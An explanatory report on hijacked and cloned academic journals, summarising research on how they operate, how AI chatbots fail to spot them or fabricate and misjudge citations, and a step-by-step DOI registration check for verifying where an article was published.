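# How AI research assistants should detect hijacked and cloned journals

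## What hijacked and cloned journals are

A hijacked journal is a fraudulent publication that poses as a real scholarly journal. Its operators copy the real journal's title, serial number and other details onto a website, invite researchers to submit papers, and charge them for publication. They skip peer review, in which independent experts assess a paper before a journal accepts it. In *Journal hijacking*, Anna Abalkina reports more than 400 documented cases since 2012. Articles from these sites appear in search engines, scholarly databases and the reference lists of respectable journals, so an AI assistant that searches the web can find one and present it as peer-reviewed research.

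The literature uses "cloned" in two senses. Abalkina uses "cloned journals" as another name for hijacked journals in general, and *Clone journals* (Asim and Sorooshian, 2020) also treats the terms as synonyms. But *Detecting a network of hijacked journals by its archive* (Abalkina, 2021) at one point uses "clone journal" for a single method of hijacking, listed alongside the registration of expired web addresses. Here, *hijacked journal* is the general term, and *cloned site* means only a hijacked journal that imitates the genuine journal's site at a new web address.

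### How a reader knows which journal a paper is in

Someone who opens a paper online usually identifies the journal by the title, publisher's name, list of editors and perhaps impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite the journal) shown on the page. The ISSN, an eight-digit serial number that identifies the journal, appears nearby. Anyone can copy all of this text. Two early counterfeits displayed impact factors, postal addresses, ISSNs and editorial boards that listed real scientists, according to Physics Today's *Cybercriminals create counterfeit journal websites* (2013). Most of the hijacked journals that Abalkina examined in 2021 used the original journal's ISSN.

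Fraudsters can also fake DOIs, although a DOI looks harder to fake. A DOI is a registered identifier for a single work, which begins with "10." and leads to a web page through doi.org. The part before the slash is the DOI prefix, assigned to the organisation that first registered the DOI. When a publisher registers a DOI, it deposits a registration record containing the work's title, journal, publisher, authors and web address. Crossref, the largest agency that registers DOIs for scholarly works, keeps these records open, and software can query them. But a fraudster can print an unregistered string of digits on a page. Some invent DOIs that begin with 12, 16 or 20 instead of 10. *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (Orduña-Malea, 2025) reports that others reuse the DOI of an unrelated publication. A few register real DOIs, which costs money and leaves a record.

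Many researchers settle doubts about a journal by looking it up in a citation index, a database of papers and their citations such as Scopus, Web of Science or Google Scholar. This check can fail without any sign of trouble. The hijacker displays the real journal's ISSN, so a search for that number brings up an accurate entry for a journal the hijacker doesn't own. *Unmasking Greenwashing* describes this weakness in Web of Science. Sometimes the index itself links to the counterfeit site. In *My journal was hijacked*, Müller reports that in 2023 he found Scopus linking to a counterfeit of the Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems, which he edits. Scopus took more than two months to delete the link.

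Two sites cannot use the same web address at the same time, so a hijacker must either choose a new address or acquire the journal's original one.

### The two methods

To clone a journal, a fraudster registers a new web address and builds a site there under the journal's name. This works best when the genuine journal exists only in print, because the counterfeit is then its only visible presence online. It also works well with journals published in local languages, and Abalkina singles out Chinese titles. When the journal already has a site, hijackers often pick an address that looks respectable at a glance. In 2024 a counterfeit Journal of Academic Ethics appeared at an address closely modelled on that of the journals portal of CSIC, Spain's national research council, although Springer Nature publishes the real journal.

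In a domain takeover, a fraudster acquires the journal's own web address. A journal registers its domain for a fixed term. If it closes, moves elsewhere or forgets to renew, anyone can register the name, and every old link to the journal then leads to the new owner's site. *Three journals’ web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions* (Abalkina, 2023) describes how this happened to the Journal of Academic Leadership. Its expired domain was on sale for $3,000 in December 2021 and had a buyer by March 2022. The address now hosts a fake journal, which Scopus linked to for a time. In 2015, the journalist John Bohannon had found the same thing with GMP Review and Ludus Vitalis, whose lapsed domains Web of Science still listed as their official homepages. The Russian Law Journal is a later case.

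Comparing a site's address with the genuine journal's address exposes a cloned site, but it doesn't detect a takeover, because the address is still correct and only its owner has changed.

Abalkina's 2021 paper mentions another method, in which hijackers break into a journal's site and also register an alternative address. Orduña-Malea classifies break-ins separately, as "hacked journals", because the intruder manipulates the real journal from inside.

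### The business

Hijackers sell quick publication under the title of a recognized journal. Many universities require papers in indexed journals for a doctorate or a promotion, and some pay a bonus for them. One of the authors who contacted Müller needed two publications in Scopus-indexed journals to advance her career. A hijacked journal typically accepts a paper within days, on almost any subject.

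Reported fees vary so widely that price alone is a poor guide to whether a journal is hijacked. Authors told Müller that they had paid up to $375. Watson (2018), in *The fight against fraud continues*, relays the case of a man who paid $600 and got no answer when he asked for a refund. Victims told Abalkina about fees of up to $1,000 for a hijacked journal that could get the article into Scopus, and Orduña-Malea gives a usual range of €500 to €2,000 or more. Abalkina also lists very low charges, around $25, as a warning sign, and explains them by the limited means of authors in countries such as India, Indonesia and Uzbekistan.

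A hijacked journal costs little to set up because a domain is cheap and recycled articles fill the back issues. The registrant can usually stay anonymous. In late 2025 Abalkina told Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions of scientific papers, that she estimated some hijacked journals with content in Scopus could earn more than $1 million within several months.

The fraudsters find customers through mass emails, some sent to addresses they collect from conference proceedings. They also find them through paper mills, companies that sell ready-made papers or places in the author list. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) traces 22 papers from a Russian mill to three hijacked journals. The mill seems to have been a victim too, since its contracts then obliged it to place similar papers in legitimate journals.

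It is unclear how many authors know they are paying a hijacked journal. In 2021 Abalkina found little evidence either way and proposed the question as a subject for research. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) describes both naive authors who believe they have submitted to a reputable journal and dishonest ones who knowingly send in weak or even computer-generated papers. So although an article in a hijacked journal has had no peer review, it may be honest research by someone who lost both the fee and the paper.

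### Which journals hijackers choose

The ideal target for hijackers is a journal that is listed in an index but hard to find online. Abalkina's 2021 sample included print journals without websites, niche titles on art, archaeology or weapons, and journals that had closed or changed their names. For example, the Journal of Interdisciplinary Cycle Research became Biological Rhythm Research in 1994, and hijackers revived the old title with its old ISSN. Hijackers also used the name of Novyi Mir, a Russian literary magazine, for a multidisciplinary science journal. Different groups target the same kinds of journal, so some journals have several counterfeits, such as the Seybold Journal, which has five.

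Hijackers long left the large publishers mostly alone, although Asim and Sorooshian name the Journal of the American Medical Association among the victims. Readers knew the big publishers' page designs well enough to spot a crude copy. That protection weakened in 2024, when a company calling itself "Springer Global Publication" put out near-perfect copies of journals from Elsevier, Springer and others (Retraction Watch, *New hijacking scam targets Elsevier, Springer Nature and other major publishers*, 2024). By late 2025, Abalkina was seeing a growing number of Elsevier titles hijacked, including the Journal of Informetrics, a leading journal on the measurement of science.

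### Early history

In the Research Information interview *Journal hijackers target science and open access*, Mehrdad Jalalian, an Iranian physician and journal editor, recounts the discovery of the first cases. Early in 2012, researchers began telling him about journals with real impact factors that would accept a paper in any field for a few hundred dollars. One was the Swiss journal Archives des Sciences. Jalalian found a second website for it that was only weeks old, and the journal confirmed that the site was counterfeit. The other two early cases were Wulfenia, from Austria, and the Texas Journal of Science. He began to call such titles "hijacked journals".

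The frauds had started some months earlier. Jalalian dates them to October 2011 in CTSNet's *The shocking story of fake journal impact factors and bogus journals*, while the survey in *The Full Story of 90 Hijacked Journals* (Jalalian and Dadkhah, 2015) begins in August 2011. Expired domains were used almost from the start. *A Decade in Hijacked Journals* (Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid, 2024) mentions one from which a criminal launched three hijacked journals in 2012.

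Lists of known cases soon followed. Abalkina credits the first to Jeffrey Beall, an American librarian better known for his list of predatory journals. Beall stopped updating his list of hijacked journals in 2017. Jalalian published his own list, with 19 titles, in June 2014. Abalkina found her first case in 2020, a counterfeit of Talent Development and Excellence that had placed nearly 500 articles in Scopus. She then traced recycled texts from one fake archive to another and found 62 web addresses for 57 hijacked journals, most of them apparently run by the same person or group. In May 2022, she and Retraction Watch launched the Hijacked Journal Checker, a public list that has since grown to more than 400 entries.

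### Other dubious sources

Hijacked journals are easy to confuse with several other kinds of bad source, and a check that catches one kind may let another through.

A predatory journal publishes under its own name and takes fees while giving little or no peer review. Fraud can be hard to distinguish from low quality in these journals. In *Unveiling the Predators*, Šamárek and Martinek (2025) quote a definition that 43 experts agreed on in 2019, but still find no consensus on how to apply the label. Because a predatory journal doesn't impersonate another journal, there is no genuine original to look for, and an assistant has to check how the editors treat submissions.

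A bought-out journal is a real journal legally sold to an owner who lowers its standards, often without announcing the sale. *Invasion of the journal snatchers* (Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar, 2025) identifies at least 36 journals that one network of companies has acquired since 2020. Many of them raised their fees and published more after the sale. The publisher of *Kurdish Studies* sold it in 2022 without informing the editors, who resigned and warned that articles after volume 10, issue 2 had not been peer reviewed. Such a journal's title and ISSN are authentic and its older papers may be sound, so an assistant should check whether an article appeared before or after the sale.

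An invented journal has no genuine counterpart. *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (NBC News, 2026) describes a network of fake journals that had published more than a hundred AI-generated papers, some under the names of real professors. One of these papers appeared on the Google Scholar profile of Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who had not known of it. Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, found a similar group through a Google Scholar alert, according to an Inside Higher Ed report quoted in *Fake Academic Journals Publish AI-Generated Papers Under Professors’ Names* (LaChance, 2026). Because there is no original to compare, an assistant has to look for traces of the journal outside its own website and for evidence that the named author wrote the paper.

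A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist, often produced by a language model. *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* (Information for Practice, 2026) describes how Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore were asked for a copy of a 2023 paper on e-learning that was attributed to them but that they had never written. An assistant can detect such a reference by checking whether the work exists. An article in a hijacked journal passes this check because it does exist, as a page with a title, authors and text.

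### Why AI assistants are exposed

A person visiting a hijacked journal's website can look around the whole site and may notice an engineering paper in a literary magazine's contents list, a promise of acceptance within days, or an odd web address. An assistant often has much less to go on, because its search tool may return only the text of one page, or a passage from it, without the contents list and call for papers that would have warned a person.

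Search rankings give little protection against counterfeit journals. Google and Bing both placed the counterfeit of Müller's journal among their top results, and its makers had also optimized the site for Google Scholar. Following citations from good journals is not safe either. In *Improper legitimization of hijacked journals through citations*, Abalkina, Cabanac and colleagues (2022) searched established journals for articles from January 2021 to January 2022 that named any of 12 hijacked titles. They checked the 1,421 results by hand and found that 828 cited papers from the hijacked versions, an average of about two new articles a day. The true figure is probably higher, since more than 200 hijacked journals were known by then.

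Even a close reading of the retrieved page may not reveal that a journal has been cloned. The criminals who copied Müller's journal downloaded its entire open-access catalogue and added fabricated articles to various issues, some under the names of previous contributors. An assistant that retrieved one page from that site could be reading a faithful copy of a reviewed paper or a fabricated one published under a real scholar's name.

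## How well AI assistants recognise hijacked journals

Few researchers have tested AI systems directly on hijacked journals, and the only study that compares many systems on a set of journals dates from early 2025. Far more studies test whether AI systems cite works that exist, report them accurately and notice retractions. Those abilities help, but a system can do all three and still present an article from a cloned site as peer-reviewed research.

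### Direct tests

Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2025), in *Benchmarking AI chatbots*, tested seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Qwen, Perplexity and Claude) on hijacked medical journals. Their test set contained 21 hijacked journals known from earlier work, 10 newly detected ones, and the genuine version of each. They used three types of question, asking the chatbots to give information about hijacked journals, identify hijacked websites and verify genuine ones.

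The chatbots could explain what hijacked journals are, but they could not reliably identify the hijacked titles or the real ones. Copilot did best but still made mistakes. The paper concluded that chatbots were not yet reliable for this task and might inadvertently promote hijacked journals.

Because the set included genuine journals, a chatbot could not do well by calling everything suspicious. The 10 new cases also made it harder to succeed by repeating names from a published list. Still, 31 hijacked journals from one field are a small sample, and the results are old. *Benchmarking AI chatbots* appeared in the February 2026 issue of the journal Diagnosis but was submitted in March 2025, and the companies have since put much more capable models behind these products. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a current assistant would fail, but better evidence that a system can describe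 this fraud correctly without being able to spot it.

The same three researchers had taken part in an earlier test. In *Diagnosis Unreliability of ChatGPT for Journal Evaluation*, Dadkhah, Oermann and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT about the quality and authenticity of each web address listed on the Hijacked Journal Checker in July 2023. ChatGPT recommended about 30% of them as reputable. The team did not report a matching test on genuine journals, so the result does not show how often ChatGPT would wrongly flag those. They also built a small chatbot and supplied it with a list of hijacked journals and the research on them. It correctly answered the questions that ChatGPT had got wrong, which is unsurprising because the answers were in its data.

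A later test went better. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Predatory Scientific Journals* (Shakotko, 2026) describes two websites called Acervo Journal, whose addresses differed only in their endings. Both claimed to be in Scopus, displayed the same electronic ISSN and charged foreign authors $400. Shakotko's own checks were inconclusive, because Scopus did list a journal with that title and ISSN, and an ordinary Google search did not find the original in Brazil. He then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot which of the two sites Scopus indexed and whether the links might be fake. All three rejected both sites and identified the genuine journal as Acervo: Revista do Arquivo Nacional, which Brazil's National Archives publishes twice a year. ChatGPT also suggested that the genuine publisher might have set up the two sites to earn money. Shakotko thought this implausible,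 because the real journal is specialised and the two sites accept papers on almost anything.

This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the question contained two hints. Shakotko put two sites with the same name side by side and mentioned that they might be fake. An assistant that finds one of these sites among twenty search results while working on another question gets neither hint.

Traffic data suggest that AI tools already lead people to hijacked journals. *Hijacked medical journals and the risk to scholarly integrity* (Pallás, Dadkhah and Dávid, 2026) used the web analytics service Semrush to study 380 known cases. More than half of the journals were still active, and their visitors came mainly through email, search engines and AI tools. The data count visits but don't show what an AI tool had told the visitor, so some people may have followed a link in a warning.

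### Four questions about a citation

Studies of AI citations address four easily confused questions: whether the cited work exists, whether it supports the claim, whether a journal has retracted it, and whether the venue really is the journal whose name it uses. Almost all the published figures concern the first three.

The largest studies examine whether cited works exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large research repositories, arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for each cited title in two scholarly databases, used a language model to set aside references to non-academic material, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the excess over the rate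 from before language models became common. They estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in the four repositories in 2025. In August of that year, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN.

Human gatekeepers caught few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references passed arXiv's moderation, which isn't meant to check reference lists. They also examined the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

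Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe a smaller investigation with more manual checking. Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI ran an automated tool over more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and the journalists then examined the 100 most suspicious. They found that 65 had at least one reference to an apparently non-existent work. In another 22, the suspicious references were to genuine publications, and the remaining 13 papers were unclear. Some of the unclear papers cited regional journals in languages other than English. Hijackers favour such journals, so it may be hardest to establish whether a cited work exists when hijacking is most likely.

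*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent study of whether cited pages support the claims they are cited for. The researchers had 14 language models search the web and write reports with citations. A program then extracted each claim, fetched the page cited for it, and checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it backed the specific facts. A language model judged topic and facts, and the researchers reviewed a sample of its factual judgements. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages backed the facts only 39% to 77% of the time.

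Two models' factual scores fell when Onweller and colleagues let them make more tool calls (searches and other uses of a tool). As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages.

Support is also a weak point in other evaluations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mainly examines whether cited web addresses exist, but also cites DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. In *DREAM* (2026), a research agent built with the LangChain software scored about 75 to 80 for attaching sources to its claims but only about 10 to 20 for representing those sources faithfully.

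Detecting retractions is more like detecting hijacked journals, because an article can look sound while the warning about it is published elsewhere. Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes an experiment by Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, and his team. They collected 217 articles that had been retracted or had attracted serious concerns, gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts, and asked it to assess the quality of each article 30 times. They deliberately did not ask about retractions, since an ordinary user wouldn't. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a formal concern, and most of the articles received high scores. When the team asked whether particular claims from retracted articles were true, ChatGPT called them true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and false only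 1% of the time.

Chatbots often fail to identify retracted papers even when asked directly. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports on an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which ones had been retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 papers by other researchers named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts.

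The gap between those two error rates suggests that the chatbots partly judged papers by their author's reputation. Judging papers by their journal's reputation would be particularly harmful with hijacked journals, because the counterfeit and the genuine journal share a name, and a chatbot that suspects one could easily suspect honest papers in the other. The answers also changed over time. When Metze's team queried seven of the chatbots again three months later, some replies no longer gave a verdict and only called a paper "worth double-checking".

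Both retraction experiments date from 2025, and current models may do better. The experiments still show why the phrasing of a researcher's question matters. Like ChatGPT in Thelwall's experiment, an assistant writing a literature review has not been asked whether anything is wrong with the sources.

No study measures the authenticity of the venue on a comparable scale. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, finds no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. The benchmark by Hegedűs and colleagues does test the venue, but through direct questions about journals rather than a research task in which the assistant would have to raise the doubt itself.

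### How a cloned article passes the other checks

Suppose an honest researcher has paid a hijacked journal in good faith, and an assistant finds the resulting article on a cloned site.

The article exists, and Google Scholar may list it, in which case Zhao and colleagues' method would count a reference to it as valid. If the assistant summarises the article correctly, the page also supports the claim. All three of Onweller and colleagues' scores would then be perfect, because they compare the claim with the text of the page, regardless of who published it.

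A search for retractions will probably find nothing on an article in a hijacked journal. The genuine journal can't retract an article it never published, though its editors can warn readers about the counterfeit site. The hijackers could post a retraction notice, but they have little reason to disown work they charged for.

An article's subject may not reveal that a journal is hijacked either. *Unveiling the Hidden Menace* analyses 3,384 papers from 21 hijacked medical journals and finds that they cover most fields of medicine and typically stay within the original journal's main area. An assistant that looks for off-topic papers, such as an engineering paper in a medical journal, will catch the obvious cases but miss many of these.

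However, the article has not been peer-reviewed, and the citation names a journal that did not publish it. Its findings might be correct, but an assistant that describes them as peer-reviewed is making a false statement. Checking that the article exists, supports the claim and has not been retracted will not reveal this error.

A strict test of existence can also produce the opposite error. A tool that searches only curated databases may find no trace of an article in a hijacked journal and label the reference fabricated. The user can disprove that by clicking on the link, and may then trust the article more than before, even though the assistant was right to warn about it.

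### Why assistants miss the fraud

One cause is that a model has learned a journal's title without its web address. In their 2023 test, Dadkhah and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether a site using the name of the HFSP Journal was authentic. The site was a counterfeit, and the Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP), an international organisation that supports life sciences research, had put out an alert about it. ChatGPT relied on what it associated with the name, and replied that the journal was legitimate, that HFSP published it, and that PubMed Central, Web of Science and Scopus all indexed it.

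Models are prone to this because they learn from words that occur together. A journal's title appears next to its publisher and subject in many texts, but its web address appears in far fewer. The address of a new counterfeit may not appear in the training data at all.

Models are also poor at remembering which journal published a given article. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess the journal without searching. It was right for 32.6% of the most highly cited articles but only 2.7% of the uncited ones. A larger model, GPT-4.1, could name the journal for only a small majority of the most cited papers. Many of the wrong guesses were plausible, such as Physical Review Letters, the smaller model's most frequent answer for articles in Physical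 Review B. A model that relies on memory therefore has little chance of noticing that an obscure article never appeared in the genuine journal.

An assistant that searches the web relies less on memory, but it also retrieves text that the fraudsters wrote. When checking whether a hijacked journal is peer reviewed, it may find the answer on the fraudsters' website.

A medical hoax shows how readily chatbots accept fabricated research. In *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, da Costa describes how a Swedish researcher invented bixonimania, a condition supposedly caused by blue light, and fabricated studies of it. Within weeks, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were presenting the disease as real. A commentary on the case, KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026), calls for source verification in medical AI systems but acknowledges that polished,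 authoritative-looking sites are hard to screen out. The hoax did not involve a hijacked journal, which would have given the false studies the name and record of a real journal.

Looking for a second source should help, but search results are often not independent of one another. An assistant that searches for a hijacked title might find the counterfeit site's claim to be in Scopus, a Scopus entry with the same title and ISSN, and several papers that cite the journal. The Scopus entry may describe the genuine journal, and the citations may come from researchers who trusted the counterfeit site, so the three results can appear to agree without confirming that the site is genuine.

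The order and number of search results can add to the effect. In a commentary on six hijacked medical journals, Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2025) report that searches for certain medical keywords returned the journals' content among the top 20 results. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which research agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. If current agents share that tendency, a hijacker's site that ranks well in a search engine and appears on several pages has an advantage before the assistant judges the content.

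Repetition can even make a nonexistent publication look real. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, calls a fabricated reference a "ghost reference", whether a person or a language model produced it. When Google Scholar finds a reference in a paper's bibliography but cannot locate the cited work, it may create a record from the reference alone. The record is labelled "CITATION" and usually has no link to a full text, but it collects citations like any other entry. Later authors see the record, assume the work exists and cite it too.

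Tay examined a ghost reference that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so human error may have started the chain of citations, although Tay doubts that the dates in such poor sources are reliable. He asked the free version of ChatGPT, which could search the web, to find the paper. It confidently replied that the paper existed and gave as proof a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes found the social media post that had exposed the reference, but its conclusion varied with the wording of the question.

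Careful audits can also miss ghost references. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. This lenient rule helps keep their estimate conservative, but it could also let through a widely copied ghost reference.

Articles in hijacked journals benefit from the same loop. Abalkina, Cabanac and colleagues found that papers in established journals cite these articles. Each citation is another mention of the article that a search engine can find.

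To prevent ghost references, Tay proposes searching a fixed scholarly database instead of the open web. The database gives each passage an identifier, the model cites only that identifier, and ordinary software checks it and fills in the bibliographic details. This leaves the model almost no opportunity to invent a reference. But the method guarantees only that the work is in the database, and some databases have included articles from hijacked journals.

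## Checking a DOI and its registration record

A DOI's registration record can help establish who published an article, which an assistant can't learn by checking whether the article exists, supports a claim or has been retracted. A registration agency holds the record separately from the fraudster's website, and the record names the organisation responsible for the DOI. A quick lookup exposes hijacked journals that print unregistered DOIs or DOIs registered to someone else.

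A DOI lookup is seriously limited because whoever registers a DOI also writes its record. An impostor who pays for real DOIs can therefore make the record match the fake page in almost every detail.

### The procedure

The proposed sequence below combines advice from people who run the DOI system and people who investigate hijacked journals. None of them report how many hijacked journals their advice catches.

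1. Extract the DOI from the page, without the web address in front of it.
2. Resolve it at doi.org, ignoring the page's own link.
3. Find out which agency holds the prefix.
4. Fetch the registration record from that agency.
5. Compare the record's title, authors, journal, ISSN, publisher and web address with the page.
6. Search Crossref for other journals with the same title.

One DOI can appear in many forms, so extracting it is harder than it looks. In *Falsehoods Programmers believe about DOIs*, Wass (2024) collects the mistakes he saw during ten years at Crossref. DOIs are not case-sensitive. Older links start with dx.doi.org, and web addresses replace characters such as < with codes. A few old DOIs end in a # sign, which software may strip off by mistake. An assistant should therefore convert every DOI to its bare, lowercase form before comparing it with another.

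Wass advises developers to accept anything that might be a DOI and then test whether it exists, which is safer than relying on a fixed pattern. According to Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025), a DOI consists of "10.", a number with four or five digits, a slash and a suffix, so 10.123/abc could never be one. But Wass knows of prefixes as short as 10.11, and he gives a DOI for the actor Tom Hanks under 10.23. He also gives a "shortDOI", an official abbreviation, 10/gwg8ww, which has no full stop after the 10. Crossref's pattern would reject all of these. An assistant should dismiss only strings that don't begin with 10, and try to resolve the rest.

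Resolving a DOI means looking it up in the central directory, which redirects the reader to the registered web address. Clicking a DOI on a page may bypass the directory, because the page can display a DOI but link it directly to the fraudster's own site. Jonathan Clark, managing agent of the DOI Foundation, which governs the system, describes this trick in EIDR's *'Dodgy,' 'Fake,' 'Made Up'* (2025). (EIDR registers DOIs for films and television.) An assistant whose tool returns only a page's visible text can't see where the link goes, so it has to look up the DOI itself by opening doi.org/ followed by the DOI.

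Crossref's 2016 post *DOI-like strings and fake DOIs* describes publishers that hid links containing DOI-like strings in their pages to catch robots downloading their content. A robot that followed such a link could get its whole university blocked from the site.

Software can't always follow a real DOI to its final page. Wass traces a DOI from the publisher PLOS through three further addresses, and an Elsevier DOI to a page that redirects the reader with a script. When the final page won't load, an assistant can look up the web address stored with the DOI in the Handle System, the general directory that DOIs run on.

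Crossref is one of 12 organisations that register DOIs. An assistant that searches Crossref for a DOI registered elsewhere will find nothing and may wrongly call it fake. Entering just the prefix at doi.org shows which agency is responsible. In Crossref's examples, 10.22034 leads to mEDRA and 10.71221 to Crossref, while 10.100000 returns an error because nobody has assigned it yet.

Once the assistant has identified the agency that registered the DOI, it can request the record through that agency's public interface. Many agencies also supply machine-readable records through doi.org, though Wass found that the agency responsible for Tom Hanks's DOI did not.

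For the title search, *Hijacked Journal Detection Toolbox* (cnsodano, 2025) provides a web page that searches Crossref for duplicate journal titles and finds the member behind a DOI. The developer calls the tools unpolished and intends them for spot checks. The search examines only the first 30 results, so it can miss duplicates of a broad title such as "Science", and it doesn't cover other registration agencies. An assistant that needs to check many journals should query Crossref directly. Abalkina also recommends Crossref's own title list to see whether a hijacker has registered a journal under a new prefix.

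### When the DOI does not resolve

If a page presents a string as a DOI but it begins with 12, 16 or 20, the assistant can reject it without a lookup, because every DOI begins with "10." This check applies only to strings labelled as DOIs, since other identifiers can look similar. For example, 10524/331 is a valid Handle, an identifier from the directory that DOIs use. Some genuine works have only a Handle, a PubMed number or another identifier, so a missing DOI is not in itself a warning sign.

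A false DOI doesn't prove that the journal meant to deceive anyone, because companies sell false DOIs to publishers. In January 2026, the DOI Foundation's *Important Alerts* (2026) listed eight unauthorised schemes, including doie.org, doiref.org and doi.one. doi.org doesn't recognise these identifiers, so customers have to look them up on the seller's own site. According to Clark, many of the sellers are based in India, and some serve small publishers that think they can't afford a real agency. When a publisher using false DOIs applies to join Crossref, Crossref assumes good faith but makes the publisher remove every one, even from old PDFs, before the application can proceed.

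A link to a look-alike resolver shows that the identifier is worthless, but the journal may be either fraudulent or a victim. The list of schemes will never be complete. Clark says that hosting companies usually take a site down when he complains, but it always comes back. Some unfamiliar resolvers are legitimate, including one run by Crossref that served as a backup when the registration of doi.org once lapsed. In every case, the assistant can check whether the identifier resolves at doi.org.

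A harder case is a string in the correct format that produces a "not found" error. Clark reports that some fraudsters add an invented suffix to a real prefix. An assistant that checked only the prefix would find a legitimate publisher, possibly the right one, and accept a DOI that doesn't exist.

Legitimate journals can also publish DOIs that don't resolve. Many use Open Journal Systems, a publishing platform that assigns DOIs automatically but may not deposit them with Crossref. Registration can also fail because a publisher owes fees or has entered the wrong login details. Crossref calls these DOIs "unregistered" and doesn't regard them as fake. Some publishers have used DOI-like strings to track manuscripts before publication, and strings for rejected papers have leaked.

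People disagree about how often an unregistered DOI has an innocent cause. In *Concerns regarding stealth journal transfers and DOI mismanagement*, a post on Crossref's forum, Martín-Martín argued that the unregistered DOIs he found in bought-out journals were deliberate, because they appeared systematically after the sale, persisted, and followed the same pattern in several journals. A Crossref employee replied that the cause is usually technical and that members fix the problem once they know about it. Both may be right, because Martín-Martín was studying journals he already had reason to suspect, while the Crossref employee was describing members in general.

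Based on his criteria, we propose that the assistant try several DOIs from different issues on the same site. If the older ones work and only the newest fails, the publisher has probably not deposited it yet. If none work, a late deposit is no longer a good explanation.

The assistant can also check the genuine journal's record in Crossref, which requires members to register everything they publish after joining. If the genuine journal's other recent articles all have working DOIs, an unregistered DOI on a page presented as the journal's is suspicious.

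A DOI can appear in a citation index without being registered. Martín-Martín found that unregistered DOIs had spread to Web of Science and Scopus, and less so to OpenAlex, an open index. An assistant could also search Crossref's public list of organisations that display false DOIs and have ignored repeated requests to remove them.

### When the DOI does resolve

A registered DOI sometimes leads to an error message, a blank page or an unrelated site, such as one for gambling. Crossref says this usually means the publisher has not updated the address. An "access denied" error may be even weaker evidence of a problem, because many publishers block automated visitors. The registration record is still available in all these cases, so the assistant can compare it with the article it retrieved.

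A DOI can also lead to an unrelated site because a hijacker has taken over the journal's domain. The journal's old DOIs then lead there until the genuine publisher updates its records. Those DOIs are real and their records name the right publisher, so a working DOI for an older article doesn't rule out a takeover or show whether new articles at the same address are genuine.

Sometimes a DOI resolves but belongs to another work. Martín-Martín found articles in a few journals displaying DOIs for unrelated documents in Zenodo, an open repository. He suspects that the journals numbered their articles in sequence and used numbers that were already taken. A program that tests only whether a DOI resolves would accept these, but one that compares titles would catch them. One wrong DOI could be a copying error, but several DOIs for unrelated works on the same site are hard to explain that way.

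The assistant should tolerate some mismatches. A record may omit a subtitle or give the title in another language, so the assistant should compare the authors as well. The web address can also legitimately differ. Crossref allows several publishers to maintain pages for the same DOI, and Wass gives the example of a conference paper available from two engineering societies, the IET and the IEEE. Journals also change their names. Crossref's *Forget-me-not! How to avoid abandoning DOIs connected with previous title records* (2024) explains that a substantially renamed journal should get a new ISSN and a separate title record, while its older articles stay under the old name.

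If every detail in the DOI record matches the article, the assistant has learned only that somebody registered an article with those details. For testing, Crossref registered a DOI, 10.5555/12345678, for a fake article in a fictional journal, the Journal of Psychoceramics. Looking up the DOI returns a normal record, which names as an author Josiah Carberry, a fictional person and long-running joke at Brown University.

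Fraudsters can do the same with a real person's name. A colleague alerted Spinellis (2025) to an article published under his name, with a valid DOI, that he had neither written nor submitted. He judged from its formulaic structure and lack of evidence that a language model had written it. Comparing the author on the page with the author in the DOI record would not have exposed the fraud, because both falsely named Spinellis.

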